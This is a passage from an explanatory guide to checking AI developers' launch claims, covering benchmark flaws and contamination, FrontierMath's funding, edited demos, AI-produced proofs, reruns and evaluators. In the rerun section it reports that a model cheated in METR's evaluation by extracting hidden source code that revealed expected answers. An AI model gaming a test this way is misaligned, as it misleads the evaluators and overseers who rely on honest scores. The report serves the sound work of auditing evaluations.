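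The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had trouble with and so were more likely to be flawed. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which would have left only about 14 more tasks to gain. A new record that close to the limit is weak evidence that a model has become better at programming.

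A model can pass a flawed task if it has memorized the original solution. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software the task came from.

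OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about every task, with 15 turns to try different prompts. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced details from the description and the exact fix. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

A model is very unlikely to guess a comment word for word, so this is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material in training. It is weaker evidence about how much their scores benefited, because OpenAI published examples, not a count of the tasks each model had memorized. It also doesn't show that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark, because the projects are public and widely used, and a model could have learned the fixes from them.

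OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike the benchmark, since Claude models tended to do better on it than their general ability predicted. But OpenAI's evidence also implicates its own model, and outsiders can look up the tasks it names. Wang and colleagues' tool independently found major issues in both flawed tasks described above. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

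The audit also shows that the AI tool can miss many flawed tasks. Using the task files alone, the tool found major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed tasks after looking at just 138. The true percentages could therefore be higher than those in the table above.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But Wang and colleagues, using the same method on both benchmarks, found major issues in 12% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks and 4% of SWE-bench Verified's. A newer benchmark may have leaked less but contain more faulty tasks, so both problems are worth checking for.

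### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hidden questions

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers make up most of the weight (60%).

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had just ranked fourth on the previous version with a score of 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. On version 5 it scored 46, and Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that it fell to ninth. It may have lost one of those five places to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which entered the ranking in first place a day after the new index came out.

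Kimi was also the best "open-weight" model in the index, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader therefore grew from 3 points to 12. Strictly, Kimi didn't qualify yet, because Moonshot didn't plan to release its weights until November. The best models already available for download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

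Pearl's article suggests that Kimi may have been over-fitted, or trained so closely on public test questions that its scores overstated its general ability. Some results fit that explanation. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, with 67%. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Kimi scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test. Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the same test. But the two benchmarks measure slightly different skills. Terminal-Bench checks whether a solution passes the task's tests, and FrontierCode also assesses whether a project's maintainer would accept the code.

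A better way to assess the explanation is to see which tests Kimi lost points on. Each test's contribution to the 12-point gap is the difference between the two models' scores on that test, multiplied by the test's weight. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and says which datasets are private.

| Test | Questions | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
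| Terminal-Bench-Science | public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | private | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for nearly the whole gap, and the two public ones contribute more than the two private ones. If Kimi's main problem were over-fitting to public questions, it should have done relatively well on the public tests. HLE-Diamond is the stronger evidence against this explanation, because it is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, an older public test. Terminal-Bench-Science is weaker evidence because it is only at version 0.1, so developers probably had little time to train for it.

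Moonshot's previous model also did well on hidden questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Claude Fable 5.

Pearl quotes a different explanation from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to many Chinese labs and believed they had not made mathematics and science a priority. That fits the table, where two of the tests are scientific and a third consists of expert academic questions.

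The gap may also have grown because the new index leaves out easy questions. It counts only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2, omitting 30 that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Kimi 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models could solve all of the other 30, the gap on the full set would be 15 points. Dropping easy problems helps distinguish the leading models, but it can widen a gap even when the models' abilities haven't changed.

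The evidence suggests that Kimi's score fell mainly because the questions were harder and tested different skills, though some over-fitting in coding may also have contributed. A cleaner test for over-fitting would compare a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty. Artificial Analysis already has suitable questions, because it calibrated the public part of its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, to match the private part. A much higher score on the public part would be good evidence of over-fitting.

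In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. A buyer who needs help with scientific research should take Kimi's low score on Terminal-Bench-Science seriously, whatever the reason for it, but one who needs command-line work may still find Kimi the best choice.

### Who owns the questions

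Keeping a test's questions private gives no protection against people who have access to them. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, could see most of the problems and solutions when it announced o3's record score in December 2024.

Epoch AI had announced the benchmark that November without naming OpenAI. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, and that OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing o3. *bruce's Shortform* points out that a new version of the FrontierMath paper, dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support. OpenAI presented o3 the same day. Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

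The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

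According to Epoch's clarification, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results. It needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so OpenAI's competitors do not have the same access.

Besiroglu said in his apology that Epoch could verify results independently using a set of problems OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch was still finalising that set in January, so it could not have used the set to check o3's December score. That left only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued that a written, legally binding promise would be riskier for OpenAI to break.

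Neither the gap between o3's two scores nor GPT-5.4 Pro's results are good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But access to the problems can help a company even if it doesn't train on them, because it can choose the model version, tools and instructions that suit them, while competitors have to choose without seeing the problems.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly from the start. FrontierMath's page now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access. The ownership has not changed, so the most useful FrontierMath score for an OpenAI model is Epoch's own result on the problems whose solutions OpenAI does not have. Readers can ask for a similar result whenever a company reports a score on a test it paid for. If the company also keeps the whole test to itself, as Meta does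 with MemoryBench, outsiders cannot produce one.

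## Checking claims that rest on a demonstration or a discovery

Some launch claims have no score to check. A company shows a video of its model at work, announces that the model has solved an open problem, or reports that it worked alone for hours. The reader then has to find out what actually happened. Five questions cover most of it:

1. Did the company edit the demonstration? Find out what the model received (live video, still pictures or typed text) and what the editors cut or sped up.
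2. How many attempts did the model make? A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and a video shows only the try that worked.
3. How much did people help? They may have chosen the problem, given hints, fixed mistakes or written up the result.
4. Is the result new? Ask a specialist whether someone has already published it.
5. Can outsiders inspect it? Look for the prompts, the full recording, the code or the proof.

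### Google's Gemini video

When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, it released a "hands-on" video. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* describes a person hiding a ball in a cup, drawing a duck and playing a game with a map while Gemini comments in real time. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson discovered that the conversation never took place. According to Google's statement in TechCrunch, the company filmed the scenes first and then questioned Gemini "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

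| What the video showed | What Google had done |
|---|---|
| Gemini watches live footage | Sent Gemini still frames |
| A person talks to Gemini | Typed the prompts, which a voice reads out in the video |
| Gemini replies at once | Cut the delays and shortened the replies |
| Gemini comes up with a map game | Gave Gemini examples of a right and a wrong answer first |

Olson's explanation of the voice appears in Deseret News (2023), and the detail about the map game comes from *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* (2023).

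Google did disclose some of the editing. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes a footnote saying the company had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs. But a viewer who read that would still have believed that the conversation took place, only more slowly. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) reports that Hsiao, a Google vice-president, insisted the video "is completely real". That may fairly describe Gemini's answers, but people were impressed by the apparently live conversation. The evidence supported a smaller claim, that Gemini could interpret selected pictures with the help of typed hints, and OpenAI's GPT-4 could already do much the same.

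OpenAI was more careful with the demonstrations in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. It explains in a footnote that the clips are "edited excerpts" and that the times it gives are the elapsed times of the actual runs, so readers know not to judge Astra's speed by the length of a clip. OpenAI does not state in the footnote how many runs it made for each clip.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote on social media that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, put it more strongly, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*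 reproduces his post.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom himself does not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

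GPT-5 still did something useful by finding solutions that a specialist had missed. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was literally true, but Weil changed it to "previously unsolved", which was false. He could probably have avoided the error by messaging Bloom before posting.

OpenAI did consult specialists before its next big announcement about an Erdős problem. In May 2026 it published a disproof of the 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026), supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom, accompanied the announcement. Bloom's support is good evidence that the result was new, since he had publicly rejected the earlier claim.

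In August, OpenAI released ten more results, on problems where it said the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. It called them "a selection" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. He also wanted to see the prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's statement that people prepared the manuscripts together with the model.

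Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a different kind of complaint from some mathematicians, who think a company doing high-level research should follow the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results and would make small updates that week.

### The 722 manuscripts

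On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all by an unreleased model. In one, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Before that, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width.

This time OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. It got a result on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. For another 27% of the 372, the model solved special cases.

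The failures affect what a mathematician with one particular problem should expect from the model, and how much computing it will take, but they don't make any of the proofs less valid. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each failed attempt used as much, the model needed the equivalent of about 32 hours of this thinking for every result.

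OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one paper and that the other two used a construction from it. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The withdrawals and repairs together affected about 2% of the manuscripts.

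An error in one paper can spread to others because the papers build on each other. For example, the model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof uses two other new results from the same release, so anyone checking it has to check three papers.

OpenAI published much less about its procedure. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's work for only ten of the results. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complains that readers know nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. He is wrong about the failure rate, which readers can estimate roughly because OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted. Readers can check a proof without knowing how it was found, so his other points matter little for deciding whether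 a theorem is true. They matter more for predicting how well the model will do outside mathematics, where answers are often much harder to verify.

### What a proof checker establishes

Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The author states the theorem precisely in code and then writes the proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, so it rejects a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument. Readers do not have to trust the author, whether a person or an AI. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

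The share of the release with such proofs depends on what one counts. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at about 45%. Leech and colleagues give 42% for complete certificates. Buzzard also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, so readers must rely on the written argument for the conjecture itself.

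A person must compare the formal statement with the original problem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, since any attempt to prove the false statement will fail.

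A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally wrote that n must be both greater than 3 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the theorem would have no cases to prove, and Lean would accept a very short, correct proof that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

The comparison is much harder for some results than for others. The formal statement of the result on the zeta function takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so an expert can read it quickly. Another company, Axiom, has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand Axiom's statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

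Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one group were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This argument works well for a claim that a list is complete, but not for a statement that an error might make trivial.

Someone also has to run the code and confirm that it adds no assumptions of its own, which can take a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory on the 13 million lines. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which he could check that it compiled. Lean itself can also contain bugs, and in 2026 its developers fixed one that affected its logical soundness.

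Five weeks after the October release, people had not yet finished these checks for many of the papers, though Buzzard expected no failures. He stressed that anyone could do the checks, which is true of few launch claims.

### Hours of unattended work

A proof checker examines only the finished proof, so it cannot confirm a claim that the model worked alone. OpenAI made such a claim about the October results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Together with the estimate of three hours per result, this suggests that someone starts the model and then leaves it to work unattended.

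The three hours are an amount of computing, expressed as ChatGPT Pro usage, so the actual run may have been shorter or longer. "Most" allows for exceptions, and OpenAI says the zeta function result did not come from its standard procedure. A single prompt can also contain a lot of help, such as a suggested method or a list of useful papers.

To support the claim for each result, OpenAI would need to publish the exact prompt and a time-stamped log of everything the model did and every message it received. It would also need to list the runs it stopped or restarted, and say who recognised a successful proof and who edited the paper. The ten published prompts are a start, but OpenAI chose them and they cover under 3% of the 372 problems.

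Publishing every log may be impractical, but it would be almost as good for an outside auditor to read the complete logs of 30 results chosen at random. If people had intervened in a tenth of all the results, a sample of 30 would include none of those cases only about 4% of the time. Finding no intervention in the sample would be good evidence that the model usually worked alone.

Anthropic's Fermat project, announced in September 2026, needs similar evidence. Hales reports that it generated the 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard's test supports the claim that the code compiles, but it cannot show how long the work took or how often people stepped in. When the company Math Inc. used AI to translate a proof of the prime number theorem into Lean in September 2025, people had to guide the AI whenever it got stuck, so Hales calls the result only a "quasi-autoformalization".

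The number of lines is also a poor measure of the work. Hales mentions a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Anthropic's model started from a known proof of Fermat's theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) identifies the model's source as a 1995 exposition of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Translating that into Lean was a huge task, which Buzzard had been attempting by a more modern route, but it takes a different ability from solving an open problem.

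Outsiders can avoid much of this investigation by setting the task themselves. In the First Proof project, a team of mathematicians chooses the research problems and the rules. In a February 2026 pilot, companies' opaque internal efforts did far better than their public models. The team then introduced stricter protocols. According to Scientific American, only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them.

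## Reproducing a result independently

The checks so far rely on what developers and others have published. The last check is to run the test again, or to find someone outside the company who has. A rerun can confirm that the developer reported its score correctly. It can also show what score other people get, though this often requires different settings.

### How to rerun a launch test

1. Save a dated copy of the claim and record the exact name of the model. OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's scores within about a day of the launch, as Forlini reported, so two testers could easily have checked different numbers.
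2. Get access. Ordinary paid access shows what customers get. A test of dangerous abilities usually needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.
3. Choose the harness. The developer's own harness shows whether the published number is right, and a common one shows how the model compares with rivals under equal conditions.
4. Set the budget, the effort level and the scoring rule before seeing any results. A tester who decides these later may stop when the score looks right.
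5. Repeat the run, so that one lucky or unlucky attempt doesn't decide the result.
6. Publish the logs, which record everything the model did. For a private test, publish the logs for a few questions and then retire those questions.
7. Send the result to the developer and publish its reply. The developer may find a real fault, as OpenAI did in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, but it should not be able to block publication.

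Reading the logs can change the score. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release. It detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on ten and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 67% if the tester drops those ten tasks.

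A rerun on the same tasks should be judged against the variation between runs. The usual standard error is the wrong measure because it mostly reflects chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, and those tasks are the same both times. Suppose a test has 66 tasks and the model has an even chance of solving each of 20 of them, while the other 46 always come out the same way. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A single run by the developer and an average of three runs by an outsider will then typically differ by about four points, even if both did everything right. A rerun that scores two points lower is therefore no evidence that the developer exaggerated.

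### What a rerun costs

ARC Prize's runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. The twelve runs on the semi-private games covered six effort levels in two harnesses and cost about $359,000 in total. Running all six levels five times in the standard harness alone would cost $1.2 million, which helps explain why ARC Prize runs each configuration once.

A tester with $45,000 could afford one run at maximum effort in each harness. That would check the developer's number and allow a comparison with rivals under equal conditions, but it would not show how much results vary between runs. Two adapter runs would instead give a rough idea of that variation, but no comparison with rivals.

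Testing people is also expensive. ARC Prize tested about 500 people, paying each $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person attended one session, the sessions cost about $57,500 before bonuses, a little more than the cost of two runs of Astra at maximum effort.

Many tests cost less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* puts the cost of running the nine evaluations then in its Intelligence Index at $3,013.30. The academic project *GardenBench* runs about a hundred everyday tasks on models from seven companies for under $50, cheap enough to repeat every day. But it cites research that found the cost of benchmarking leading models rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Harder tests are one reason. Astra's average cost per task was $1.67 on the launch-day version of the Artificial Analysis index and $3.26 on the September version that added longer office and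 command-line tasks.

### Who does the testing

| Evaluator | Access | Funding | Conflict of interest to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes (UK AISI, US CAISI) | Agreements with developers, sometimes before release and without safeguards | Taxes | Governments also want AI investment and need developers' cooperation |
| METR | Public models, and early access under confidentiality agreements | Donations | The developer may have to approve the report |
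| Epoch AI | Public models, sometimes early access | Grants, donations and commissions | It has taken money from companies whose models it tests |
| Artificial Analysis, Vals AI | Public models, sometimes early access | Business customers and investors | Companies in the rankings may also be customers |
| Arena (formerly LMArena) | Providers submit their models | Business customers and investors | It helps providers choose between unreleased versions |
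| Academics | Mostly ordinary paid access | Research grants or an employer | Some work for companies that compete in the rankings |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the only public bodies in the table. Both can get versions of a model that aren't available to customers. CAISI has also evaluated Chinese models. Academics who pay for ordinary customer access can test less, but they don't need anyone's permission.

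METR's evaluation of Sol shows how privileged access can reduce an evaluator's independence. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning. METR could not have got any of these in full by buying access. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post. The published version includes the unflattering finding about cheating, but readers have no way to know whether OpenAI removed anything.

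Epoch AI has commercial ties to the companies it tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind paid for the study that looked for selective reporting by DeepMind and seven other developers. OpenAI's launch page for Astra also quotes an Epoch employee, Greg Burnham, as saying, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." Epoch later published some unfavourable results about Astra. The quotation doesn't make Epoch's scores wrong, but readers should give more weight to the scores than to praise that the developer selected.

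In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend steady public and philanthropic funding for evaluation outside the leading AI companies. They want several kinds of institution to do the work, so that it doesn't depend on just one. The argument is sound, though RAND could benefit from this funding, since it names itself among the organisations that already do such work.

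### What outsiders found about GPT-6 Astra

Outside results for Astra appeared on launch day, 3 September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it a score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On a knowledge test, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for Sol. But it did worse than Sol on four other tests, including GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' adaptation of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that the launch tables leave out.

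The French IT site LeMagIT reported the next day that the independent evaluators Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had tempered OpenAI's claims, finding no major advance. On the same day, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index, on which Astra led Sol by four points. On the following version, also published in September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. By the end of October, on version 5, Astra was second with 57, one point behind the newer Claude Opus 5.5.

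Astra went from trailing Fable 5.1 by five points to tying it because the tests changed, so the claim that they tie means little without the index's version number. All four tests on which Astra had done worse than Sol were gone by version 5. There is little reason to suspect favouritism towards OpenAI. Artificial Analysis had been planning version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. Its stated aims were harder, more realistic tasks and more private questions. It also removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which Astra had the highest score in OpenAI's table.

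The later September index is also the best check on OpenAI's own numbers, because it includes two benchmarks from the launch tables. Artificial Analysis ran all 66 tasks three times for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. For AutomationBench, it used 657 held-out tasks. The AutomationBench scores below are the share of workflows in which the model met every objective without breaking a rule.

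| Test and model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 59.1% | +1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 39.9% | +2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 52.0% | −3.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 49.0% | −3.6 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 41.6% | +0.2 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | 32.1% | +0.7 |
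| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 28.3% | +1.4 |

OpenAI's scores for its own models are close to the outside results, and each is slightly lower. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 7.1 in the rerun. Ordinary variation between runs could explain any single difference.

The AutomationBench run also shows how much the scoring rule matters. With partial credit for completed objectives, Astra scored 68.5%, less than two points ahead of Grok 4.6. When only fully completed workflows counted, Astra scored 41.6% in the same run, more than nine points ahead of Fable 5.1.

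OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the best model for software engineering to date" had less support. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports results from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

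On launch day, Artificial Analysis also put Fable 5.1 ahead on its Coding Agent Index, by 70 to 67. OpenAI's table included Astra's 67.0 from that index but had a dash for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was two days old, so OpenAI may not have had its score in time. Artificial Analysis tested each model in its developer's coding tool, so the index compares products more than bare models. Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench supports a narrower claim about command-line tasks, many of which aren't software engineering.

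### Epoch AI's test of real work

Rerunning a benchmark can confirm a score without showing whether the model is useful. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons for a gap between scores and usefulness. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for specific benchmarks. Many benchmarks also measure progress over older models, so their scores are weak evidence of how a model compares with a person.

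Epoch gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to their work. Models had to gather context and use tools. In October 2026, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% of the available marks.

The November round covered six models, including the new Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, a gap of 17 points. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, so a scoring rule that counted only work of employee quality would have given them all zero. Both descriptions are correct. The 17-point gap is useful to someone who will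 correct the model's drafts, but anyone hoping to use them unread needs to know that no model met the standard.

Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason for Epoch to grade by hand, since many cheaper tests use a model as the judge.

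Hand-graded scores depend partly on the graders' taste, and all the tasks come from one research group. Other outside tests from the same month gave conflicting results for the two models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra, an improvement that doesn't appear in Epoch's averages for the two Astra models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it calls the model bad at software engineering.

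GDPx, a benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields that its makers consider most valuable for leading models. These include chip design, law and quantitative trading, but deliberately exclude government and real estate. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field has about 19, and a score near 50% in one field has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A buyer would learn more from testing the models on twenty of their own tasks than from the disagreement between these rankings.

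### The UK's cyber range

Some claims are too dangerous for most outsiders to check. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a relevant test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for a model to break into. The network was hardened, and the institute had not planted a way in.

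Both models took over the network without help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. The institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's rating for both models.

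The job was easier than a real attack because the developer's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, so the result doesn't show that they could have got in from the planned starting point. The original security research is still good evidence of skill. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same extra access.

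"Every completed run" also excludes runs that ended early, and a perfect record over a few runs doesn't rule out failures. Ten successes in ten attempts, for example, is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. That uncertainty matters little for the rating, because an attacker who can try again for $168 doesn't need the model to succeed every time.

The institute should rerun the test with the error corrected. It did disclose the error, which at least let readers work out which conclusions depend on it.

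### Whether developers' scores run high

Several well-known reruns scored far below the developer's figure. On FrontierMath, Epoch's scores for o3 and o3-mini were less than half of OpenAI's. *GardenBench* cites a 2023 case in which Google reported 71.8% for Gemini Pro on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but outside researchers measured 65.2%. Google and the researchers both used five worked examples in the prompt, so their methods differed less than those in the o3 cases.

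These cases don't show how large the gap between developers' scores and outside scores typically is, because people write about the reruns that disagree. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the two for the same models on the same tests. Even Ho and colleagues, who looked for selective reporting, did not compare two scores for the same model on one test.

Across the seven pairs in the Astra table, the outside scores are 0.2 points lower on average, and the typical difference in either direction is about two points. For the three scores that OpenAI reported for its own models, the outside scores are 1.3 points higher on average. Seven pairs from one launch and one evaluator are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, especially as the evaluator chose both tests. But they suggest that large gaps come mainly from different model versions, harnesses or computing budgets,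 since every large gap except the one for Gemini Pro involved at least one of these.

A proper study would start from every score in a year's launch tables and look for an outside run with the same version, effort level and harness. It would also have to count the scores that nobody could rerun. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, which compiled scores for 34 models from ten developers, flagged unverified scores and left them out of its core analysis of 23 models.

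### Evaluators' mistakes and models that disappear

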